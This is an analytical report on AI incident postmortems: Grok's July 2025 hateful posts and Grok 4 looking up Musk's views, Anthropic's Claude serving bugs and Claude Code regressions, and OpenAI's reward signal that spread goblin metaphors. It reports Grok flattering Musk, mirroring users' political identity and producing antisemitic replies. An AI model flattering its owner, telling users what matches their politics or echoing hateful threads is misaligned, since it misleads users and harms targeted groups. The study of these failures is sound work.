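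The published prompts may even have distracted people from the real problem. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported on a new published instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased. The article appeared on the morning of July 8, more than seven hours before xAI disabled the account, but no one outside the company could read the instructions that xAI eventually blamed. xAI itself first responded by removing a directive from the published prompt that day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

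That directive may still have contributed. It had encouraged "politically incorrect" answers, much like one of the three blamed lines, and xAI did not say whether its ablations had covered it. By July 15, the prompt again included a similar instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, according to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*. xAI could have compared the account's replies with and without that instruction after deleting the eleven others, but it published no such comparison.

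In May an employee changed the prompt directly, but in July a code update changed it as a side effect, so the promised review of prompt edits would have helped only if it had also covered changes to the surrounding code. The round-the-clock monitoring did not stop the posts quickly either. Even if staff first noticed them just before noon, they left the account running for another three hours.

xAI also said that it tested changes before release, including by trying the account's prompt on the range of personalities found on X. Either the July update skipped these tests or it passed them, and the statement doesn't say which. The members of Congress asked about this directly. They wanted to know what checks xAI had added after May, whether the July update had followed the usual process, and whether anyone had seen warning signs before its release.

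### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 in the same week. Users noticed that when they asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it often searched X for Musk's. In a test by Willison, the model received a request for a one-word answer about which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and it searched Musk's posts for terms such as "Israel" and "Gaza". A question about the best type of mango prompted no such search, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

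The system prompt told the model to look for sources representing all sides and contained no instruction to consult Musk. Willison's best guess was that Grok 4 had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, so it looked for his views when a user asked for its own. When users asked "Who should one support" instead of "Who do you support", the model gave a longer answer based on a range of sources.

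xAI's own explanation was similar. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), in *xAI*, the company wrote that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI also explained another fault. When users asked for Grok's surname, the model searched the web because it had none, and found a viral joke about the name it had called itself during the July 8 episode. Deleting the eleven instructions had not removed what people wrote about that episode, and a model with a search tool could still find it.

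By July 15, xAI had added lines to Grok's system prompt telling it to base its answers on independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and not to trust outside sources about its own identity. xAI published both changes and said it was monitoring the results. Two days earlier, xAI had written in a comment in the prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", so it seems to have regarded the prompt as a temporary remedy.

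The promises from May could not have prevented this episode, because they concerned prompts and monitoring, and there was no bad instruction for a reviewer to reject. The published prompt still helped outsiders diagnose the problem by giving them a reason to look for the cause elsewhere. Tests before release might have caught the behavior. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI said it had run internal evaluations but gave no details, and that it released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading labs usually publish.

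### Was the July fault independent of the model?

xAI wrote that the update behind the July posts was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok", a phrase that The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025) also quotes. As a description of the trigger, this could well be right. The company changed code rather than weights that night, and it said no other service that used its models was affected. If those services ran the same model without the eleven instructions, they suggest that the instructions were necessary for the failure.

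It doesn't follow that the model had no part in it. A disposition is a tendency, acquired in training, to respond in a certain way across many prompts. A line in a prompt can trigger behavior while the model's dispositions determine how extreme it becomes. Suppose that engineers gave the same hateful threads to two models, with these invented results:

| Share of replies that are hateful | Without the three lines | With the three lines |
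|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 20% |
| Model B | 0% | 1% |

Removing the lines eliminates the problem in Model A, so the lines pass the counterfactual test for a root cause. But replacing Model A with Model B also eliminates almost all of the problem, so Model A's training is a root cause too. An ablation that uses only Model A can show only that the lines are a cause.

Musk's comments contradict a broad reading of xAI's claim. On July 12, the day the statement appeared, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes the post. Musk already had reasons to blame the training data. In June he had complained about Grok's answers and proposed using the model to rewrite "the entire corpus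 of human knowledge" and retraining on the result, according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025).

Outside experts also disagreed about the cause. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the prompt changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic material from its training data. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, a researcher named Messing said that the data might have grown more hateful as X relaxed its moderation, but that nobody could be sure without seeing it. Engadget noted that a gradual change in the data would not explain such a sudden change in Grok's behavior. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read argued that editing a prompt is rarely enough to change a chatbot's personality so completely. He also reported one user's suspicion that xAI had quietly started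 running the account on Grok 4 before its official release, which would mean that the model had changed as well as the prompt.

Two experiments could help separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of Grok's training. The first is to give the eleven instructions and the same threads to several companies' models. If they all produce hateful replies at similar rates, the instructions are mostly to blame. If Grok's rate is far higher, its training is also to blame. The second is to paraphrase the three lines and test them on Grok. If "match the mood of the thread" produces hateful replies as often as the original wording, Grok has a general tendency to copy the tone of hateful threads, and deleting the three lines doesn't remove that tendency.

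xAI might also have had evidence from its own history. The instructions were deprecated, so the company had presumably used them before. If they had caused no such trouble with an earlier version of Grok, then something else must have changed by July. The statement doesn't say when they were last in use or how the account behaved at the time.

xAI reported neither of the two experiments. The New York Times ran a related one, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes. Reporters gave Grok 41 political questions under several of the system prompts xAI had used, and also tested a version for businesses that ran without those prompts. That version's answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the prompts produced much of Grok's political slant.

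The model's training still seemed to affect what a prompt could do. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times as reporting that, by July 11, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. The Times measured political opinions rather than replies to hateful threads, so its results can't establish what happened on July 8.

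Kröger and Barkett tested models from three companies by asking a chatbot the same questions on two occasions, converting the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculating whether the two sets differed by more than chance would explain. They compared Grok 4's published prompt with a version they had edited to favor a conservative Christian worldview. The method correctly classified all 50 comparisons, 37 with the edited prompt and 13 with no change to the prompt.

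Outsiders could use this method to notice an edit that xAI had not published, but not to judge whether the edit was harmful, since even a typo in a prompt can shift the answers enough to be detected. At the 5% threshold that the researchers used, a daily test on one topic would also produce about 18 false alarms a year.

### What happened afterward

Publishing the prompts has had some lasting benefits. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users think about system prompts, used the public record to show how quickly xAI rewrote Grok's instructions over one week. But xAI's July changes did not end the problems they were meant to fix.

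Later, Grok gave users absurdly flattering answers about Musk, including that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Particle News' *Grok's Founder-Flattering Answers Lead to Deletions and System-Prompt Change* reported that Musk blamed adversarial prompts, questions designed to draw out such answers. xAI changed the system prompt again to stop Grok from using older posts by Musk, xAI or Grok itself as context. The July 15 line about independent analysis had targeted much the same habit. Google's Gemini, by contrast, answered that James was clearly fitter. The companies' prompts differ as well as their models, so this comparison doesn't prove that Grok's training was the cause. But the fault returned after a prompt fix, which makes that explanation more likely.

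Grok also did worse than other leading models on antisemitism after the July repair. Between August and October 2025, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, tested six models in more than 25,000 conversations meant to resemble ordinary use. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) gave Claude the highest score, 80 out of 100. Grok came last, 59 points behind, according to Ground News. The test mostly measured whether models recognized and rebutted hateful ideas, not whether they volunteered them. Still, deleting the eleven instructions had not made Grok good at handling antisemitic material.

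Manny Rayner of the University of South Australia and colleagues compared Grok 4 with four other leading models on controversial questions. They found that Grok's views were much like those of the other models, according to PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding*. Whatever disposition contributed to the July posts may therefore be narrower than a general political slant.

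By January 2026, the European Union had opened an investigation into whether xAI was complying with the EU's Digital Services Act, after 35 attorneys general signed a letter raising concerns. Grok's problems also extended beyond text. OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions deepfake images, which a review of system prompts might do little to prevent.

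xAI has since written more formal safety policies. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published in August, concentrated on malicious use and loss of control, and neither category is an obvious fit for a company's own faulty instructions. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) commits the company to managing risks in different versions of a model both before and after deployment. To prevent another July 8, xAI would have to apply the same discipline to changes in prompts and the code around them.

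Grok still adapts to its users in ways that other models do not. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) simulated users who revealed their political identity while discussing abortion and then asked about gun control. Only Grok's answers on gun control mirrored the identity the user had revealed. This resembles the mirroring that xAI blamed on its instruction about tone, but the audit could not determine whether training or something else caused it.

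The audit also found large differences between versions. Grok 3, tested in February 2026, took a position on abortion in no more than 8% of its early answers. Grok 4.3, tested in July 2026, did so in its first answer to 34% of strongly liberal users. Grok 3 is no longer available to query, so outsiders can't test the eleven instructions on the model that probably wrote the July 2025 posts.

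## Claude's quality complaints of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published two postmortems on complaints that Claude had become worse. Both times it traced the complaints to the software around the model, though many users had blamed the model itself. The faults in August and September 2025 were in the servers that run Claude, and those in March and April 2026 were in the settings, harness and system prompt of Claude Code.

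In April 2024, after users complained that Claude 3 had declined since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2024). That argument holds only if the software is the same everywhere. In 2025 Anthropic was running Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), each of which needed its own optimizations, so the same model file could give worse answers on some servers than on others.

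### Short requests on the wrong servers

According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the first complaints arrived in early August and were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. By late August they were so frequent and persistent that the company investigated and found three separate bugs.

The earliest error began on August 5. Anthropic had configured some servers for a coming version of Sonnet 4 with a million-token context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once). It mistakenly sent 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to those servers. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, sent many more short requests there. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic did not explain why servers set up for long texts gave worse answers to short ones.

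The share of requests understates how many people were affected. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A small error rate can affect many users if they each send many messages. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted (1 − 0.992<sup>45</sup> ≈ 0.30).

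The chances were not independent because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that a server that had answered one message usually answered the next ones too. One programmer could therefore get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague using the same model for similar questions noticed nothing. The error was far less common on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

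Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4. It marked the bug as resolved on its status page on September 9, but according to the postmortem, the rollout finished on September 16 on Anthropic's own platform and September 18 on Amazon's.

### Corrupted words

On August 25 Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. The configuration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic rolled the change back.

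Anthropic had already disclosed part of this. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, noted its earlier report of serving bugs that affected the two Opus models for 56.5 hours, which fits the postmortem's dates for the corruption. A program can easily detect stray Thai characters, and Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

### How a server can lose the likeliest word

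The third bug was much harder to see because it usually replaced a good word with another plausible one. Servers normally draw each token from a limited group of candidates. In top-p sampling, they build this group by adding tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until the total probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999.

Suppose a model has written "Water freezes at zero degrees" and only four words could come next. This example uses invented probabilities and a threshold of 0.99.

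| Next word | Model's probability | Chance on a working server | Chance if the server loses "Celsius" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 0.90 | 90.9% | 0% |
| centigrade | 0.06 | 6.1% | 60% |
| and | 0.03 | 3.0% | 30% |
| Fahrenheit | 0.01 | 0% | 10% |

On a working server, the probabilities of the first three words add up to 0.99, which is enough to reach the threshold, so the server never picks "Fahrenheit". If the server loses "Celsius", the probabilities of the other three words add up to only 0.10. That is below the threshold, so the server keeps all three and picks "Fahrenheit", the false answer, one time in ten. The other nine times the sentence can still turn out true, which helps to explain why ordinary tests missed the fault.

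The bug's history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, when they should always choose it. The engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers to make them faster. Different steps could then disagree about which token was most probable. For example, if one step rounds the top probability from 0.4118 up to 0.412, and another discards every token whose unrounded probability is below 0.412, the top token is lost.

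On August 26, 2025, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the rounding problem, and it removed the workaround. Removing the workaround exposed a second bug in approximate top-k, a shortcut that finds the most probable tokens quickly by tolerating errors among the least probable ones. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut returned completely wrong results and could lose the top token. The engineers had thought that fixing the rounding problem made the workaround unnecessary, but either bug could cause the same symptom on its own.

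The shortcut also failed erratically, so the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. The failures depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether the engineers had debugging tools on. A short program that reproduced the fault on TPUs gave correct results on ordinary processors.

Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the new code for that model on September 4. It did the same for Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing user reports that fit the bug. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 despite extensive work, but rolled back that model as a precaution. On September 9, its status page had listed Sonnet 4 as affected without qualification. To fix the bug permanently, the company replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

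### Why the complaints matched no single cause

The reports looked like random decline because users described different problems and many others had none. One user might find Thai words in an answer, another might see odd mistakes in Haiku chats, and a third might have a Sonnet conversation stuck on the wrong server. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic did not connect the two at first because it had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes.

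Anthropic's evaluations did not help it find the routing error. When 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, the error could lower a benchmark score by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every misrouted answer failed. Evaluations that did not pass through the public routing system could not detect it at all. Anthropic later promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve the public. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported that the company admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

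Anthropic also promised to develop evaluations that could better distinguish a working implementation from a broken one, and to build faster tools for investigating users' feedback without weakening their privacy.

Some engineers thought that the company relied too heavily on evaluations. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quoted a programmer, Mike Hearn, who noticed an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. The published test for the compiler bug only printed its results, so a person had to notice that they were wrong. The criticism is persuasive for the top-k fault, because a program can compare the shortcut's output with the exact calculation to check that it kept the most probable token, and nobody has to judge the quality of Claude's writing. But the fault appeared only in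 some configurations, so the test would have to try many of them.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Complaints returned in 2026, although the servers were working normally. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code that also affected the related products Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set Claude Code's default reasoning effort to high. Some users complained that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which in its tests had made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the medium default. On April 7 the company reversed the change, which it later called "the wrong tradeoff".

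The next change, on March 26, introduced a true bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. The servers also store a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, so they don't have to reprocess it all for the next message. If a user leaves for more than an hour, the cache expires and the servers have to process the whole conversation again. In an extreme example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, a user returns to a conversation of 900,000 tokens and their next message uses up a significant part of their allowance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. To reduce this processing, Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once, when the user came back.

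Instead, the software deleted it on every later turn. Suppose a user returns to a session with five blocks of reasoning, and the model adds one more each turn.

| Request after the break | Reasoning Anthropic meant to send | Reasoning the software sent |
|---|---|---|
| First | Block 5 | Block 5 |
| Second | Blocks 5 and 6 | Block 6 |
| Third | Blocks 5, 6 and 7 | Block 7 |

The model still had access to the files it had changed, but to less and less of its reasoning for changing them. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the model lost even its reasoning from the current turn. Users reported that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself, and chose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

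The last change was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write more than its predecessor, so Anthropic told it to use no more than 25 words between tool calls (requests to open a file or run a command) and to keep final answers within 100 words unless the task required more detail. Anthropic found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing and released the line with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

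The ablation that led Anthropic to withdraw the line on April 20 used a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic published the size of the effect, which xAI did not do after its own prompt ablation, but it did not name the evaluation or give the number of runs. Readers would need both to judge so small a drop. The company also wrote that the line had done harm "in combination with other prompt changes", but did not identify those changes or report how the line performed without them.

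### Why users and staff saw different products

Each change affected different people at different times. On April 1, a programmer who had chosen high effort and worked in short sessions would have noticed nothing. For a colleague who kept the default effort and left sessions idle over long lunches, the model would have reasoned less and kept forgetting why it had done things. Raising the effort setting, as the company advised, would not have stopped the forgetting, so the colleague could reasonably have concluded that the setting was irrelevant and the model itself had become worse.

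Anthropic wrote that neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code initially reproduced the problems. But its tests of the effort setting had measured a slight loss in quality before the release, and the company had misjudged how much users would care.

Human and automated reviews, automated tests, and use by employees all failed to catch the deletion bug. It appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a test could not reproduce it without including that pause. Two experiments also hid the bug from engineers. One involved message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested public versions.

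Anthropic called idle sessions a "corner case", but some heavy users had them often. Willison estimated in a comment on Anthropic's postmortem that he prompted more in sessions he had left for an hour or more than in new ones, and he had 11 of these older sessions open at the time. A test suite built around fresh tasks would miss much of his ordinary work.

The length limit was easier to reproduce because it was in every prompt, but Anthropic's first set of evaluations was too narrow to detect its effect.

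### How investigators found the faults

Anthropic credited users who had submitted conversations through Claude Code's feedback command or posted specific examples that others could reproduce. Cherny, writing as bcherny on the forum Hacker News, described checking five such conversations. The software's records showed that all five had run at high effort, so the lower default had not caused the errors. He then compared turns within the conversations and found that Claude had been correct on turns with deep reasoning but had done no reasoning on those where it invented facts, including the version of a programming interface and a list of software packages.

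Cherny suspected adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn, and suggested switching it off. Of the two users who reported results, one described a huge improvement but could not share the conversations, and the other, who had provided examples before, still got poor answers. Anthropic could have tested the idea more thoroughly by resampling, that is, by rerunning many times the turns in which the model had invented facts, with the feature on and off. If Anthropic did so, it did not publish the results.

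After finding the deletion bug, the engineers used it to back-test Code Review, Anthropic's tool for checking proposed code changes. They ran the tool on the changes that had introduced the bug to see whether it would have caught the bug. The bug arose from how Claude Code's context management interacted with extended reasoning and the API, so a reviewer who looked at only one codebase could easily miss it. When given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

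This is useful evidence that a newer model with more context can catch a subtle mistake. It does not show how well the tool would work in daily use, because a reviewer that objects to every change would also catch this bug. To measure that, Anthropic would need to give the same reviewer many harmless changes and count the false alarms, and it did not report such a count. Reviewers also may not have had access to Opus 4.7 in March, since Anthropic released it only in April.

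### Could the remedies of 2025 have worked in 2026?

Anthropic's 2025 promises addressed server failures, but the faults of 2026 arose in Claude Code's harness and prompt. An evaluation that sends questions directly to Anthropic's public servers would have missed these faults because it bypasses both. The promised evaluations could have helped only if Anthropic had also run them through the public version of Claude Code.

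| Promise from 2025 | Lower default effort | Deleted reasoning | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sensitive evaluations | Tests had already detected a small loss | Useful only if the test included an hour's pause | Could have caught it before release, given enough kinds of coding task |
| Continuous evaluation of public systems | Could have confirmed the loss | Useful only through Claude Code, with a pause | Could have caught it after release |
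| Faster investigation of user feedback | Could have revealed users' objections sooner | Could have linked complaints to resumed sessions | Could have shortened its four days in use |

Better tools for studying feedback probably offered the best chance of catching the deletion bug. An engineer who sorted complaints about forgetfulness by how long each session had been idle might have seen the pattern quickly. The 2026 postmortem does not mention the 2025 promises, so outsiders can't tell whether the tools failed or Anthropic had not finished them.

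Besides putting more employees on the public version of Claude Code, Anthropic promised in 2026 to improve Code Review and to test every system prompt change with a broad set of evaluations for each model. It also promised to continue its ablations and to gradually release changes that might reduce intelligence. The broader evaluations are the most convincing remedy, since a wider set had already detected the effect of the length limit. A longer trial is less convincing by itself, because the length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. None of the published remedies specifically requires testing sessions that have been idle for an hour, though employees who use the public version may now encounter faults in such sessions themselves.

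### Complaints that the three changes do not explain

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chip company AMD. According to VentureBeat, she posted an analysis on April 2 of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. She estimated that Claude's reasoning had become much shallower from February onward. She also found that Claude had begun to edit files before reading enough of the surrounding code and was stopping too early more often.

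Cherny, writing as bcherny, replied that Anthropic had stopped showing the model's reasoning in the interface, which also removed it from the stored files that Laurenzo had probably analyzed. Her data might therefore show less reasoning even if the model was reasoning as much as before. This is a fair objection to her estimate of reasoning depth, but it does not explain the change in how often Claude read files before editing them, which she could count without seeing the reasoning.

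The postmortem also does not explain why the decline Laurenzo reported began in February, when the earliest of Anthropic's three changes was on March 4. In his reply, Cherny listed adaptive thinking, which became the default on February 9, among the changes that could have affected her results. The postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking, even to rule it out.

Complaints about usage limits have several possible explanations too. Anthropic believed that the deletion bug had drained users' allowances by forcing the servers to process conversations again. But on March 26, the day the bug appeared, the company announced that users would reach their session limits faster at busy times, and estimated that 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before. According to VentureBeat, on March 6 it had also changed how long it kept some cached conversations. Anthropic did not publish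 figures separating the effects of these changes.

Other outside evidence was weaker. BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models invent facts, announced on April 12 that Opus 4.6's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. The earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30. Paul Calcraft, a software researcher, pointed out that on the six shared tasks the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, and that most of that drop came from a single result.

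After the postmortem, a Reddit user reported that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt. The user built a program to counteract them and got better answers, which InfoQ took as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. The support is weak because the program targeted five kinds of failure at once, including Claude's tendency not to reread its sources. Others complained that Claude Code delegated work to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected. This is another possible cause, which the postmortem does not discuss.

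Anthropic's release notes leave some questions open. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) records the return to high effort on April 7 for business customers, people who paid by usage, and people who used Claude through other companies' clouds. That entry does not mention individual subscribers, although the postmortem does not limit the reversal to particular groups of users. The notes for the version that fixed the deletion bug list dozens of fixes, but a user would not recognize any of them as this one.

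### The delay and the denial

Users were angry about how long Anthropic took to accept their complaints. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on April 14 that Cherny had defended the lower effort setting as a response to feedback, and that Anthropic had announced it in a pop-up message and its release notes. When Anthropic published its postmortem nine days later, some users said the company had "gaslit" them by suggesting that nothing was wrong. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Dave Kennedy, the head of the security firm TrustedSec, who welcomed the explanation but said that "a month to get this out is crummy". It also quoted Anthropic's reply that it had documented the causes in full.

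LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argued that developers need warnings during an incident, not only a detailed explanation weeks later. Anthropic could have given such a warning before it knew the cause, by announcing in March that it was investigating reports of worse performance. Programmers would then have known to check Claude's work more carefully, and might have sent in more examples. The company had posted such updates in September 2025.

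Many users suspected that Anthropic was weakening Claude to save computing power, which the company has repeatedly denied. In 2025 it wrote that it never reduced quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic*). In 2026 it claimed more broadly that it never intentionally degraded its models.

The faults of 2025 support the narrower denial. A compiler bug that sometimes picks the wrong word is an unlikely way to save money, and the repair made the servers slightly less efficient. The evidence from 2026 is more ambiguous. Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort, knowing that quality would fall slightly. Users could raise it again, and the company said it wanted to reduce delays and help people stay within their limits. A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic had deleted old reasoning mainly to cut its own costs. The same change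 could save money for both the company and its users, so the motive can't be determined from the published record.

The broader denial soon stopped being true. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had hidden restrictions that deliberately weakened some answers for reasons unrelated to server load. The company estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic apologized and agreed to make the restrictions visible after researchers protested.

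## OpenAI's search for the source of goblin metaphors

ChatGPT had developed a habit of using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. Unlike Anthropic's two investigations, which found causes in the software around Claude, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces the habit to the model's training, specifically to a reward signal intended for a single optional personality.

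An occasional goblin metaphor does little harm, but the habit was unusually easy to measure. A text search can count the word "goblin" in millions of answers, whereas someone has to judge whether an answer is flattering. OpenAI could therefore check which of its reward signals favored the word. It had published no such comparison for GPT-4o's flattery, and only suspected that the thumbs-up signal contributed to it.

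### The first count

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025. Users had complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and staff were checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

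OpenAI did not find this especially alarming and did not pursue it. The percentages alone are not enough to judge whether that was sensible, because the account doesn't include an absolute rate. A rise of 175% could mean the word went from 4 to 11 answers in 100,000, or from 4 to 11 in 100.

The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 reported seeing the word "goblin" in almost every conversation, once three times in four messages, in phrases such as "hiding exclusions like little goblins". OpenAI also noticed the increase and began a second analysis.

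### Sorting the goblins by personality

ChatGPT's users could choose among several personalities, each with its own system prompt. The prompt for "Nerdy" described a mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI broke down ChatGPT's responses by personality and found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions.

Suppose that ChatGPT gave 100,000 responses containing 300 goblins. These totals are invented, but the shares are OpenAI's.

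| Personality | Responses | Goblin mentions | Mentions per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 2,500 | 200 | 80 |
| All others | 97,500 | 100 | about 1 |
| Total | 100,000 | 300 | 3 |

The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 27 times its proportional share. Its rate of goblin mentions was about 78 times that of the other personalities combined.

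OpenAI reasoned that if the models were just repeating an internet fashion, the word would have appeared more evenly. This reasoning is sound, but the split can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of training. Almost any model will use more whimsical metaphors when asked for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy personality may talk about fantasy games more than most. OpenAI treated the prompt as only a partial explanation.

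Comparing versions helps separate the effect of the prompt from that of the weights. Goblin mentions under Nerdy rose by 3,881% from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, according to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*. If the Nerdy prompt stayed the same, it can't explain a 40-fold increase by itself, and the new weights are the most likely cause.

### Finding the reward that favored them

OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare the scores of answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of answers to the same task that contained neither. Comparing answers to the same task matters because fantasy stories will mention goblins more often than tax calculations, and may also score higher for unrelated reasons.

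Suppose a user asks why a program keeps crashing. If two answers that blame goblins score 0.8 and 0.7, and two without goblins score 0.6 and 0.5 (again, invented figures), the goblin answers have an average advantage of 0.2. When OpenAI made this comparison, the signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. It gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

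A signal unrelated to goblins would favor them in roughly half of the datasets by chance. Whether 76.2% is surprising depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI did not report. If the signal favored goblins in 16 of 21 datasets, an unrelated signal would reach at least that share about 1.3% of the time, and a search through dozens of signals could easily find one that did. If it favored them in 160 of 210, chance would not be a plausible explanation. Knowing the typical size of the advantage would also help, since a tiny one might have little effect on training.

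It is also unclear whether the signal favored goblins themselves or playfulness, since answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways. Engineers could check this without any training by replacing "goblin" with "problem" in the same answer and scoring it again. The diagnosis would hold either way, because a signal that favors playful answers still makes goblins more common if those answers contain them. But the repair might fail if the signal favors playfulness in general, because it could produce a new tic once the goblins are gone.

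### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of goblin mentions occurred under other personalities. To see whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training in samples with and without the prompt. They rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both. In a hypothetical case, mentions could quadruple from 2% to 8% of answers with the prompt and from 0.05% to 0.2% without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training.

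This can happen because the same weights produce every answer, whatever the prompt. But it doesn't always happen. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe experiments prompted partly by OpenAI's account. They trained small open models on answers that all mentioned goblins, keeping the system prompt fixed, and then tested them with other prompts. On average across three personas, the trained model mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under its training persona and only 0.4% under other prompts. The habit was similarly confined when the training persona was taken from the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

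The result changed when the researchers first trained the model on goblins with no system prompt. After that training alone, goblins appeared in 46.4% of answers under other prompts. A second round, which used only the persona prompts, raised the figure to 68.0%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a default persona, the model's ordinary manner as an assistant, which influences its answers under every prompt. They theorize that the effects of training spread widely to other prompts if it changes the default persona, but stay confined to the trained persona if that persona is very different from the default.

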